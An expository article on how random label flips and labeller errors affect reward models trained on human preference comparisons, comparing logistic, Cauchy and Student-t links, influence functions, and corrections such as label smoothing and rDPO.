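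Smaller margins alone do no harm when a developer only needs the best of several responses, but changes in the ranking are more worrying. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa reversed the clean model's ranking on 11% of test pairs, and with 30% swapped, it did so on 20%. Accuracy fell by less than this because the clean model was wrong on about a third of the pairs, so some reversals corrected its errors.

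The rewards also depended more on response length. Their correlation with length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped. With 50% swapped, the ordinary correlation was back at 0.15, but the rank correlation, which ignores the size of the rewards, reached 0.39. A network cannot learn from random swaps that longer is better, so the swaps probably weakened the preference signal, and the network's existing tendency to score by length then had more effect on the rewards.

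Wu then used the reward models to choose among up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The gain over a random choice, as scored by the clean reward model, fell from 0.335 with clean labels to about zero with 50% swapped. These gains measure agreement with the clean model rather than human judgments of quality, and the 0.335 comes from the clean model scoring its own choices. Wu also warns that the top score given by the model trained with 50% swapped labels still rose as the number of candidates grew. This would happen with any scoring rule, since the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of 32.

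### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Wu's most surprising result came from swapping 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the highest margins, which should be the easy ones, or on those with the lowest. Swapping the hard pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both networks and made DeBERTa reverse the clean model's preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the easy pairs were swapped, which left the signal largely intact. Taken at face value, this weakens the case for heavy-tailed links, because the errors they are meant to resist do less harm.

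Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most of the learning signal. This is true when labels are correct, because the logistic loss gives a correctly labeled easy pair almost no weight. But swapping the label on an easy pair raises its weight to nearly 1 and trains the model in the wrong direction.

A simple calculation predicts the opposite result. The calculation uses normally distributed reward differences with a standard deviation of 2, labels that follow the logistic curve, and a model that can only stretch, shrink or reverse the true rewards. Swapping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs shrinks the fitted rewards by about a tenth and leaves their order unchanged, while swapping the labels on the clearest 30% reverses the order. A neural network is far more flexible than this model, so the calculation does not refute the experiment. But Wu does not specify which model's margins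 separated the easy pairs from the hard ones, and the experiment needs replicating before anyone relies on its result.

### More data makes up for random flips

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models with and without 25% label noise, on datasets of two sizes. The table gives the models' accuracy on held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback, the source of the training data, and on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs from other sources.

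| Network | Training pairs | Held-out pairs: clean | Held-out pairs: 25% noise | RewardBench: clean | RewardBench: 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 68.8% | 66.0% | 64.5% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 72.1% | 69.5% | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| Gemma2 2B | 40,000 | 74.5% | 71.2% | 75.7% | 67.5% |
| Gemma2 2B | 400,000 | 76.6% | 74.5% | 77.5% | 76.4% |

Noise lowered scores on held-out pairs by two to three points in every case, and a network trained on 400,000 noisy pairs did at least as well as one trained on 40,000 clean ones. This roughly agrees with theory, which predicts that at a flip rate of 25%, matching the precision of clean labels takes about four times as many labels on a near-tie and about nine times as many on a pair where 90% of people agree.

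The largest loss on RewardBench was 8.2 points, for Gemma2 2B with the smaller dataset. Most of it came from the reasoning questions, where accuracy fell from 75% to 53%, while accuracy on ordinary chat questions hardly changed. Noise can therefore have little effect on a reward model's average accuracy and still make it much less accurate in one area, especially when data are scarce.

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) found that the best RewardBench score of a Bradley-Terry model declined steadily at flip rates of 10–20% and that the model fell to chance at 50%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used labels on a seven-point scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and a version of the logistic model designed for such grades. Moving labels by one grade made almost no difference, even when every label was moved. Replacing 25% of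 the labels with random grades also left performance at the level of the clean data. Only about 11% of the labels favoured the wrong response in that test, because a random grade falls on the wrong side of the scale three times in seven.

### A third of labels changed, mostly on near-ties

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies a dataset whose label errors were purely random. A reward model with 70 billion parameters replaced the human labeller, so the true rewards were known. It scored 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300,000 comparisons for training much smaller reward models. In the clean version, the response with the higher score always won. In the noisy version, it won with the probability given by the logistic curve, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

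So many labels changed that most of the reward differences must have been small. If they were normally distributed, their standard deviation was a little under 1, and hardly any of the changed labels were outliers.

Aouad and colleagues then used each small reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest true reward this achieved. With clean labels, the gain over a random response grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. With noisy labels, the same law fit slightly less well, explaining 95% of the variation instead of 99% for the smallest reward model. Their theory predicts the same law in both cases, with noise changing only the constant that multiplies it.

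The law suggests that extra noise of this kind reduces reward only slightly when data are plentiful. If the noise were equivalent to losing three quarters of the 300,000 comparisons, for example, $\sqrt{\log M}$ would fall by 6%. We can't tell from a good fit to the curve how much reward was lost to the noise, though, because a lower curve can have the same shape.

### What is left for a robust link to repair

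The labels in Aouad and colleagues' data follow the logistic curve exactly, so the logistic loss is the correct one, and with enough data no other link, including a robust one, can do better. A robust link also cannot correct a bias that most labellers share, because it would discount the labellers who disagree with that bias.

Random flips leave more room for improvement, but not much. If reward differences again have a standard deviation of 2 and 10% of labels are flipped, only about 0.5% of labels contradict a difference above 4, and more than nine in ten of those are flips. Among labels that contradict a difference below 1, only about 15% are flips, and the rest are real judgments on close comparisons. A large negative margin is therefore good evidence of a flip, but fewer than one flip in 20 produces a margin below −4.

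This also assumes that the reward model's rewards are right, which is often untrue. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model that got 433 RewardBench pairs wrong by an average margin of 3.8, and some by as much as 20. If the benchmark's labels are right, these large negative margins were the model's mistakes. If such pairs had appeared in training, a link that discounts outliers would have corrected these mistakes more slowly.

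Heavy noise can also hide outliers by shrinking the reward model's margins. As Wu swapped more labels, the share of test pairs that the model ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost nothing, and the share it ranked wrongly with high confidence did not rise. When all the margins are small, no label is enough of an outlier for the tail of the link to matter.

A heavy-tailed link should help most when a dataset is mostly clean but contains a few gross errors on easy pairs. The reward model can then learn large margins from the correct labels, and the wrong labels conflict sharply with those margins. Wu's swap of the easy pairs comes closest to this, but it reversed the labels on all of the easiest 30%, so the model had no correct labels on such pairs to learn from. A better test would reverse one or two percent of the labels, scattered among easy pairs, and leave the other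 easy pairs correctly labeled.

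## How far can one outlying comparison move the rewards?

The link controls how much weight the loss gives a grossly wrong label, but the label's effect on the fit also depends on how strongly the model's parameters affect its margin, which the link does not control.

### The weight of a surprising label

At large negative margins, the comparison weight $w(z) = f(z)/F(z)$ follows from the tail of the link. Under a Student-t link, $F(-u)$ is close to $c\,u^{-\nu}$ for some constant $c$, so the density $f(-u)$ is close to $\nu c\,u^{-\nu-1}$, and dividing gives

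$$w(-u) \approx \frac{\nu}{u}.$$

The constant and the scale of the link both cancel. For the Cauchy link, where $\nu = 1$, the weight falls like $1/u$. The logistic tail is $e^{-u}$, which has the same size as its own derivative, so the logistic weight approaches 1. The Laplace weight is constant at every negative margin. The normal tail falls at an increasing relative rate, so its weight grows roughly in proportion to $u$.

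The next table gives the weights at matched scale, again with three degrees of freedom for the Student-t.

| Link | Margin 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −5 | −10 | −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.09 | 2.14 | 4.02 | 7.90 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Laplace | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Student-t | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
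| Cauchy | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

All five weights equal 0.5 at a margin of zero. The Student-t weight rises to a peak of 0.72 near a margin of −1.7, and by −5 it has fallen only to the Laplace weight. The Cauchy weight peaks much earlier, near −0.5, and at −5 it is about a fifth of the logistic weight. The weights at modest margins matter because most flipped labels fall there. At −2, the Student-t link with three degrees of freedom gives a weight less than a fifth below the logistic weight, and the Cauchy link gives one a little over half below it.

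The losses differ just as much. When a large negative margin doubles, the normal loss roughly quadruples and the logistic loss doubles. The Student-t loss rises by only about $\nu \log 2$, or 2.1 for $\nu = 3$, and the Cauchy loss rises by about 0.7. At a margin of −20, the loss is 82 under the normal link, 20 under the logistic, 10.7 under the Laplace, 7.8 under the Student-t and 3.9 under the Cauchy.

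No link makes the loss bounded. $F(z)$ approaches zero as $z$ falls, so $-\log F(z)$ grows without limit, though it may grow very slowly. The loss at $-u$ is $\log 2$ plus the area under the weight curve between $-u$ and zero, so that area must also grow without limit as $u$ increases. The weight therefore can't fall to zero too quickly.

### From weight to influence

Statisticians measure the effect of a single observation with the influence function. Suppose the parameters $\hat\theta$ minimize the average loss, and someone then replaces a small share $\rho$ of the data with copies of one new comparison. The rate at which the best parameters change, as $\rho$ rises from zero, is

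$$\mathrm{IF} = H^{-1}\, w(z)\, \nabla_\theta z,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Adding the comparison once to a dataset of $n$ others shifts the parameters by about $1/n$ of this. $H$ depends only on the existing data, so as the new comparison becomes more extreme, only $w(z)\,\nabla_\theta z$ changes.

$H$ does matter when comparing links, because it reflects how firmly the other data hold the rewards in place. Suppose 1,000 people compare the same two responses, 990 prefer the first, and no other data bear on either response. Every link then fits the recorded share exactly, with $F(r_1 - r_2) = 0.99$. This takes a reward difference of 4.6 under the logistic link and 40.5 under the Cauchy. One more vote for the second response lowers the logistic difference by 0.1 and the Cauchy difference by 3.6, although the fitted probability changes by the same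 amount under both. The Cauchy link gives the dissenting vote far less weight, but under it the 990 agreeing votes also do very little to hold the difference in place.

A heavy-tailed link can therefore protect a reward from an outlying comparison only if other comparisons also help determine that reward. In a reward model they do, because the same network parameters produce the rewards for every pair.

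Leaderboards that rank language models fall between these two cases, since each model has one strength and many opponents. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, used influence functions to find the votes with the most influence on which model ranked first, then removed those votes and refitted the Bradley-Terry model. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on pairs of anonymous answers, removing two of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Both votes were outliers in which the model that moved up had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

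Nobody knows whether the two votes were mistakes. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to judge them, and it rated both as atypical of what users would prefer. The ranking on MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

The logistic weight never exceeds 1, and each leaderboard vote bears on just two strengths, so no single vote can have an enormous effect. But a bounded effect can still change the order of two models that are nearly tied, as the two GPT-4 versions must have been. A Cauchy link would have given the two surprising losses less weight, but the versions would still have been nearly tied, and the order at the top might then have depended on a few other votes.

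### Extreme features

A comparison can also be influential because its two responses have very different features. In a linear reward model, the reward is $r = \beta \cdot x$, where $x$ is a list of features such as length or the number of examples. If $d$ is the preferred response's features minus the other's, the margin is $\beta \cdot d$ and its gradient with respect to $\beta$ is $d$, so the comparison's influence is proportional to $w(z)\,d$. Statisticians use the term "leverage" for the potential influence that an extreme $d$ gives a comparison.

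Suppose the model rewards length, and a labeller prefers a one-line answer to an enormously long one. The margin is negative, and both its size and the gradient grow in proportion to the difference in length, so the influence grows like $u\,w(-u)$. Under the logistic link, the influence grows like $u$, so leverage makes it unbounded even though the weight is bounded. Under the normal link, it grows like $u^2$. Under a Student-t link, $u\,w(-u)$ tends to $\nu$, so the influence levels off but does not return to zero.

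Hayashi and Eguchi (2025), in *On a class of binary regression models and their robust estimation*, study this product for models with two outcomes. They prove that it grows without limit if the link's density falls faster than some exponential, as it does for the normal, logistic and Laplace links. They also plot the product for the Cauchy link, where it stays bounded. However, the sentence after their proof reverses the condition and implies that slow tails give unbounded influence, which contradicts both the proof and the plot.

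A short derivation settles which tails are heavy enough. The weight is the derivative of $\log F$, so

$$-\log F(-u) = \log 2 + \int_0^u w(-t)\,dt .$$

If $t\,w(-t)$ never exceeds some constant $K$, the integral grows no faster than $K \log u$, so $F(-u)$ can fall no faster than $u^{-K}$. Bounded influence therefore requires a tail at least as heavy as some negative power of $u$. A link with the tail $e^{-\sqrt{u}}$ is heavy-tailed, since it falls more slowly than every exponential, but its weight is $1/(2\sqrt{u})$, so $u\,w(-u)$ grows like $\sqrt{u}$ and its influence is unbounded. The Student-t and Cauchy links meet this requirement.

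Similar conditions exist for ordinal models, in which people choose one of several ordered grades. These models place each response on a continuous scale and divide the scale into grades at cutpoints. Croux, Haesbroeck and Ruwet, in *Robust estimation for ordinal regression*, showed that maximum likelihood is not robust in such models and bounded its influence function by adding a weighting step. Iannario, Monti and colleagues, in *Robust inference for ordinal response models*, pointed out that the choice of link also affects robustness. Scalera, Iannario and Monti (2021), in *Robust link functions*, then worked out which links give bounded influence with no change to the likelihood method itself. In the version that Momozaki and Nakagawa (2022), in *Robustness against outliers in ordinal response model via divergence approach*, restate, the conditions are:

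- The influence on the cutpoints is bounded if and only if $|f'(u)/f(u)|$ stays finite as $u$ goes to plus or minus infinity.
- The influence on the coefficients $\beta$ is bounded if and only if $|u f'(u)/f(u)|$ does.

For the normal link, $f'(u)/f(u)$ is $-u$, so it meets neither condition. For the logistic link, the ratio tends to $-1$ as $u \to \infty$ and to $1$ as $u \to -\infty$, so it meets only the first. The Student-t link meets both for any finite $\nu$, because $u f'(u)/f(u)$ tends to $-(\nu+1)$. Monti (2025), in *On robust links and hypotheses testing in ordinal regression models*, has since based significance tests on links of this kind.

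All of these results let the margin grow along with the features, which limits how well they apply to reward models. Two responses can differ enormously in ways that barely affect the current model's rewards, so that $d$ is huge but $\beta \cdot d$ is close to zero. Every link then gives the label a weight of about 0.5, and the label's influence grows with $d$ without limit. A heavy tail doesn't prevent this, because it reduces the weight only of labels that contradict the model. Hayashi and Eguchi acknowledge that their measure can miss this influence, because it tracks influence only along the direction of the fitted coefficients.

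### Can the influence fall back to zero?

Even when influence is bounded, an absurd label can still affect the fit, however extreme it is. Redescending influence is a stronger property, where the effect of an observation returns to zero as the observation becomes more extreme. Momozaki and Nakagawa prove a theorem stating that under maximum likelihood the influence function of an ordinal model does not redescend for any link, which appears to rule this property out.

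Their proof works for the middle grades. The probability of a middle grade is the difference between two nearby values of $F$, and the influence of an extreme observation in that grade behaves like $u f'(u)/f(u)$. For this to approach zero, the density would have to fall more slowly than any power of $u$, including $1/u$. The area under it would then be infinite, so no probability distribution has such a density.

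A choice between two responses has no middle grade. The relevant quantity is then $u f(u)/F(-u)$, and by L'Hôpital's rule its limit is that of

$$-\left(1 + \frac{u f'(u)}{f(u)}\right).$$

With two options, the limit for a Student-t link is $\nu$, whereas the size of the limit for a middle grade is $\nu + 1$. Because of this difference of 1, the influence with two options redescends if $u f'(u)/f(u)$ tends to −1. Some proper densities have this property. For example, if the density falls like $1/(u \log^2 u)$, then $F(-u)$ and $u\,w(-u)$ both fall like $1/\log u$. Momozaki and Nakagawa discuss distributions with tails of this general type and conclude that they don't help. This is right for middle grades, but the theorem does not hold for two options.

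The exception has little practical value. For example, let $F(-u) = \tfrac12 \big/ \big(1 + \log(1 + u/2)\big)$ for positive $u$, with the other half of the curve given by symmetry. Its slope at zero is 0.25, the same as for the logistic link. The product $u\,w(-u)$ peaks at 0.32 at a margin of about −4.5, and then falls so slowly that it is still 0.20 at −100 and 0.07 at minus one million. Some such slowness is unavoidable because the area under the weight curve is infinite. Even this slow fall requires assuming that labellers pick the lower-reward response 19% of the time at a reward difference of 8 and 10% of the time at a difference of 100. For practical purposes, then, the best a link can do against such leverage is hold the influence at a constant, as the Student-t and Cauchy links do.

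### If the gradient is bounded

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, reach different conclusions because they ask a different question. They study DPO, which uses a logistic loss, before introducing their own method, Hölder-DPO. They call a loss redescending if the influence of a flipped label tends to zero as the reward of the rejected response goes to infinity. Although the reward grows without limit in this definition, they assume that the gradient of any response's log-probability never exceeds a constant $C$.

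Under that assumption, the logistic link looks much better. The gradients of the two responses differ by at most $2C$, and the weight is at most 1, so any label has bounded influence on DPO. But the weight tends to 1 for the worst labels, so their influence does not fall toward zero. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore conclude that DPO's influence is bounded but not redescending.

Their written proof has a small gap. It shows that the influence is at most some positive number and concludes that its limit is not zero, but an upper bound does not imply this. The conclusion holds if the gradients of the two responses also stay some distance apart, which is reasonable to expect when the model scores the responses very differently.

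The same test gives the opposite result for the Cauchy link. Its weight falls like $1/|z|$, and the difference between the gradients is still at most $2C$, so the influence tends to zero and the loss is redescending. The same is true of every Student-t link. Fujisawa and colleagues list five losses that fail the test, but none uses a heavy-tailed link, so this result follows from their definition but is not one of their theorems. It also requires their other assumption, that the average loss curves upwards in every direction at its minimum, which is harder to guarantee for the Cauchy loss because it is not convex.

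The next table compares the two cases. In the last column, the gradient grows in proportion to the margin, as it does in the linear model when the features become extreme.

| Link | Weight at large negative margins | Influence if the gradient is bounded | Influence if the gradient grows with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Grows like $\lvert z\rvert$ | Unbounded | Unbounded |
| Logistic, Laplace | Constant | Bounded | Unbounded |
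| Student-t | Falls like $\nu/\lvert z\rvert$ | Falls to zero | Tends to a constant |
| Cauchy | Falls like $1/\lvert z\rvert$ | Falls to zero | Tends to a constant |

In both cases, a Student-t or Cauchy link limits an outlying comparison's influence more than the logistic link does, making unbounded influence bounded or bounded influence redescending.

The bounded-gradient assumption also bounds the margin. If the gradient of each log-probability is at most $C$, and training has moved the parameters a distance $D$ from the original model, then no log-probability has changed by more than $CD$. The DPO margin is $\beta$ times the difference between two such changes, so it can't exceed $2\beta C D$ in size. Any given trained model therefore has finite rewards, and the weights at margins that occur in practice, perhaps −2 to −20, are a better guide than the limiting weights.

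### Which case describes a neural reward model?

A neural reward model is partly a linear one. The network turns the prompt and response into a long vector $h$, the final hidden state, and a last layer, or reward head, computes the reward as $W \cdot h$. For the head, the hidden states are the features. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, give the size of its gradient for one comparison under the logistic link as

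$$\sigma(-z)\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert,$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses. The first factor is the logistic weight, and the second is the leverage.

In reward models based on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, the length of $W$ stayed close to 1 throughout training. The margin is $W \cdot (h_w - h_l)$, so its size can't exceed the length of $W$ times the distance between the hidden states. When the length of $W$ is 1, a margin of −10 requires hidden states at least 10 apart. The gradient of the head is then at least 10 under the logistic link, 2.9 under the Student-t with three degrees of freedom and 1.0 under the Cauchy. Leverage on the reward head therefore grows with the margin, so a Cauchy link should bound the influence of a flipped label without reducing it to zero.

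The distances also grew during training. Hong and colleagues found that in the 3-billion-parameter version of each model, both the average distance and the spread increased, and the tail of very distant pairs lengthened. Their plots run to 40 for Qwen2.5 and 50 for Llama-3.2. So as an ordinary reward model becomes more confident, a few comparisons gain much more influence over its last layer than the rest.

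The influence of one comparison is bounded. The lengths of the hidden states stayed in narrow bands, roughly 174 to 186 for Qwen2.5 and 91 to 93 for Llama-3.2. Hong and colleagues attribute reward models' poor performance on unfamiliar responses to the spread of these lengths, but the upper limit on length matters more for influence. Two vectors of length 186 can be at most 372 apart, so the gradient of the head is bounded, as Fujisawa and colleagues assume. That bound is several times larger than the distances in the plots, though, and the linear model is the better description at ordinary margins.

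The rest of the network is harder to analyse. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts* that its gradient is also at most the logistic weight times a multiple of the distance between the hidden states, provided that the network's sensitivity to its parameters varies smoothly from one response to another. An upper bound doesn't show that distant pairs have larger gradients, so they also measured the gradients. Within groups of pairs with nearly the same margin, the gradient rose steadily with distance.

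Leverage therefore varies a great deal among equally surprising labels. On RewardBench, pairs that test reasoning had the closest hidden states and the smallest gradients, since a correct solution and a subtly wrong one can be almost identical. Safety pairs, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, were much further apart, so a mislabelled safety pair would tend to move the network more than a mislabelled reasoning pair with the same margin. Changing the link would not correct this, because the link depends only on the margin.

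Two standard techniques did not correct it either. Xie and colleagues tried layer normalization, which rescales each hidden state before it reaches the head, and gradient clipping, which shrinks any training step that exceeds a set size. Normalization standardizes the scale of the hidden states but leaves some pairs much further apart than others. Clipping limits how far one batch of comparisons can move the network, regardless of which link is used. But it shrinks the whole step, so an outlier large enough to trigger it also reduces the effect of the correct labels in the same batch.

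Xie and colleagues' method, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its hidden states, relative to a running average. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 80,000 pairs, this raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 75.4% to 80.7%, compared with 78.0% for clipping and 73.2% for layer normalization. They did not test resistance to wrong labels, but NormBT would affect it, because cancelling the distance makes a comparison's pull on the head proportional to its weight alone. That pull would be bounded under the logistic link and would fall to zero under the Cauchy. A pair whose hidden states are far apart in ways that don't affect the reward would also lose its extra pull. Xie and colleagues used only the logistic link, so NormBT with a Cauchy link remains untested. It might also have a drawback, because NormBT increases the influence of nearly identical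 pairs, and labellers may have guessed on some of those.

Influence functions describe a model that has reached the minimum of its loss, but reward models are often trained on each comparison only once. The direct effect of a label is then a single training step, whose size depends on the margin at that step. Hong and colleagues note that margins are close to zero at the start of training, where every link at matched scale gives a label the same weight of about 0.5. A flipped label in the first few batches therefore moves the rewards about as much under the Cauchy link as under the logistic. The tail of the link matters only after the model has learned enough from other comparisons to assign the flipped label a low probability.

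## Does a heavier tail recover the right rewards when labellers err at random or disagree?

A heavier tail limits how much one wrong label can affect the fitted rewards, but a large dataset may contain thousands of wrong labels, which together can still shift them. Collecting more data won't fix this if the share of wrong labels stays the same.

### Unlimited labels on every pair

Suppose the recorded labels favour response A over response B with probability $p$, errors included. If the model gives the pair a margin of $z$, measured as A's reward minus B's, the average loss is

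$$-p\log F(z) - (1-p)\log F(-z).$$

Its derivative is $\frac{f(z)}{F(z)(1-F(z))}\,\big(F(z)-p\big)$, which is zero only where $F(z) = p$. The best margin is therefore $F^{-1}(p)$, and every link reproduces the recorded probability exactly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same fact for a whole set of responses, provided the link can reproduce all the recorded probabilities at once.

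Now let each label flip with probability $\varepsilon$. If people would choose A with probability $p^*$, the data show

$$p = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p^*.$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below 50%, $p$ is above one half exactly when $p^*$ is. The margin shrinks but keeps its sign under any link. With unlimited labels and a free choice of margin for each pair, there are therefore no ordering errors for a heavy-tailed link to correct.

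Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that if a reward ranks all responses correctly, reinforcement learning on it produces a language model with a higher average true reward than the one it started from, even if the sizes of the rewards are wrong. They don't show how large the improvement is, which also depends on those sizes.

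They also prove that any "classification-calibrated" loss recovers the right order, meaning any loss whose best margin for a pair always has the right sign. The loss $-\log F$ qualifies under every link in the earlier tables. So do the symmetric losses they recommend, although these recover only the order of the rewards and not their sizes. However, their proof relies on a result about classifiers that can score each pair separately. A reward model can't do this because it gives each response one number, so the margins of overlapping pairs must be consistent with one another. There may be no set of rewards that fits every pair, and then the choice of link matters. It also matters when the network is too limited to fit the probabilities or there are too few labels to estimate them.

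### Margins that have to add up

Suppose three responses have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, so neighbouring rewards differ by 2 and the outer two by 4. If labellers follow the logistic curve but 10% of their labels flip, the better response wins 80.5% of recorded comparisons between neighbours and 88.6% between the outer two.

Under the logistic link, the best margins for these probabilities are 1.42, 1.42 and 2.05. The two short margins add up to 2.83, 38% more than the long one, so no three rewards can fit all the data. Under a Cauchy link at matched scale, the best margins are 1.81, 1.81 and 3.39. The two short margins then add up to 3.61, only 7% more than the long one.

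Because of the mismatch, the fitted rewards are a compromise. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the logistic fit gives rewards of 2.43, 1.21 and 0, and the Cauchy fit gives about 3.55, 1.78 and 0, which is much closer to the true rewards.

The Cauchy link's apparent advantage here depends on the flip rate. The next table shows the sum of the two short margins minus the long one.

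| Flip rate | Logistic | Student-t ($\nu = 3$) | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −19% | −71% |
| 1% | +8% | −8% | −59% |
| 5% | +27% | +17% | −22% |
| 10% | +38% | +33% | +7% |
| 20% | +50% | +47% | +36% |

With clean labels, the logistic link is exactly right and the Cauchy link is far off. At a true reward difference of 4, the better response wins 98.2% of comparisons, but the Cauchy link needs a difference of 22.5 to predict that win rate. Flipped labels have the opposite effect because they make upsets more common, and at a flip rate slightly below 10% the two errors happen to cancel. The Student-t link does no better than the logistic link at a flip rate of 1% and only slightly better at 10%.

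The cancellation also depends on the size of the differences. If five responses are spaced 2 apart, the best and worst differ by 8. At a flip rate of 10%, the Cauchy link's best-fitting margin for that pair is 3.91, but its margins for the four steps between them add up to 7.23, which is 85% too much. The logistic link does worse, with a margin of 2.19 for the pair and a total of 5.66 for the steps.

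When 10% of labels are flipped at random, the worse response wins at least 10% of recorded comparisons, however large the true difference. Under every link, that probability falls towards zero as the margin grows, so the flips limit the margin that the data can support for a single pair. A heavier tail raises this limit, from 2.20 for the logistic to 2.41 for the Student-t and 3.92 for the Cauchy, but doesn't remove it. The sum of the steps between two responses, however, can grow without limit.

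The mismatch can even put responses in the wrong order. Suppose labellers compare a response worth 4 directly with a response worth 0. They compare a response worth 3 only with a response worth 2, and they compare the response worth 2 with the response worth 0. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the logistic link puts the response worth 4 at 2.05 and the response worth 3 at $0.78 + 1.42 = 2.19$, so the worse response ranks higher. The Cauchy link puts them at 3.39 and 2.64, which is the correct order.

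With clean labels, the Cauchy link makes the opposite mistake. If labellers compare the response worth 3 directly with the one worth 0, but compare the response worth 4 with it only indirectly, through the one worth 2, the Cauchy link gives the response worth 3 a reward of 8.48 and the response worth 4 a reward of 6.48. The logistic link recovers 3 and 4 exactly.

These reversals contradict the theorem of Nishimori and colleagues unless the rewards can achieve the same loss as free margins. Their other assumptions don't rule the reversals out. Those assumptions require labellers to compare every pair at least occasionally, but adding the missing comparisons barely changes the fit if they are rare enough.

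A balanced design, in which labellers compare every pair equally often, prevents ranking errors under any link. Suppose response A is truly better than response B, and the recorded probabilities depend only on the difference in true reward, with or without flips. Then A beats B more often than not, and A does better than B against every other response. If a fit ranked B above A, swapping their rewards would lower the loss, because the higher reward would then go to the response with the better record against each opponent. The best fit therefore ranks A above B.

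Preference data for reward models are far from balanced, since most responses appear in only one comparison, as Sun and colleagues noted. The same arithmetic still applies when responses are grouped by kind. If labellers compare answers with no errors to answers with one, answers with one error to answers with two, and answers with no errors to answers with two, the reward model has to fit three recorded probabilities using two differences in reward.

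### Putting the errors into the model

A more direct approach is to add the floor to the model. Keep the logistic curve for the labeller's judgement and describe the recorded label by

$$F_\varepsilon(z) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(z).$$

Fitting this model by maximum likelihood with the right $\varepsilon$ recovers margins of 2, 2 and 4 in the example. Copas proposed a similar model in 1988 for yes-or-no data in which a few responses are misrecorded. He also observed that outlier-resistant fits give larger coefficients than maximum likelihood, and concluded that these coefficients need shrinking. The Cauchy link's oversized margins on clean labels are an extreme case of this inflation.

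Christiano and colleagues assume that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, which gives the same formula with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ because half of random answers are right by chance.

Unlike any link in the earlier tables, a link with a floor makes a comparison's influence return to zero at large negative margins even when the gradient grows in proportion to the margin. The comparison weight at these margins is about $\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,e^{z}$, which falls exponentially. This is possible because the loss never exceeds $-\log\varepsilon$, or 2.3 at a flip rate of 10%, whereas the loss under a link that falls to zero is unbounded.

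Two simpler corrections have become common in work on language models. Both combine the logistic loss for the recorded label, $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$, with the loss for the opposite label, $\ell(-z)$. Label smoothing, known as conservative DPO or cDPO when applied to DPO, minimizes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z).$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that this is an upper bound on the loss with a floor, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. They point out that both losses differ on average from the loss on clean labels, and propose an unbiased correction, rDPO, which subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

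$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the logistic loss on the clean label. The same formula works for a reward model.

The next table shows each method's results on the example with 10% flips, with the correct $\varepsilon$ where a method needs one. The last column is the weight of a label that contradicts a margin of 5.

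| Loss | Best margin when the true difference is 2 | Best margin when it is 4 | Weight at a margin of −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.42 | 2.05 | 0.99 |
| Cauchy | 1.81 | 3.39 | 0.19 |
| Logistic with a floor | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.05 |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 1.44 | 0.89 |
| Unbiased correction | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.12 |

Label smoothing moves the margins further from the truth because it has the same effect as flipping another 10% of the labels on purpose, which brings the total flip rate to 18%. Although it doesn't protect against wrong labels, it does protect against overconfidence. Any label that agrees with a margin above 2.2 now pulls that margin back down, so the margins can't grow without limit.

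The unbiased correction recovers the true margins but gives outliers more weight than the ordinary loss does, because it adds the constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the weight of every label, right or wrong. As Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge, a flipped label then has a stronger effect in the wrong direction, and the method relies on the correct labels gaining weight too. Recovering the right rewards on average and limiting the damage from a single label are therefore separate goals. The floor achieves both. The unbiased correction only recovers the rewards, while the Cauchy link limits the damage and sometimes comes close to recovering the rewards.

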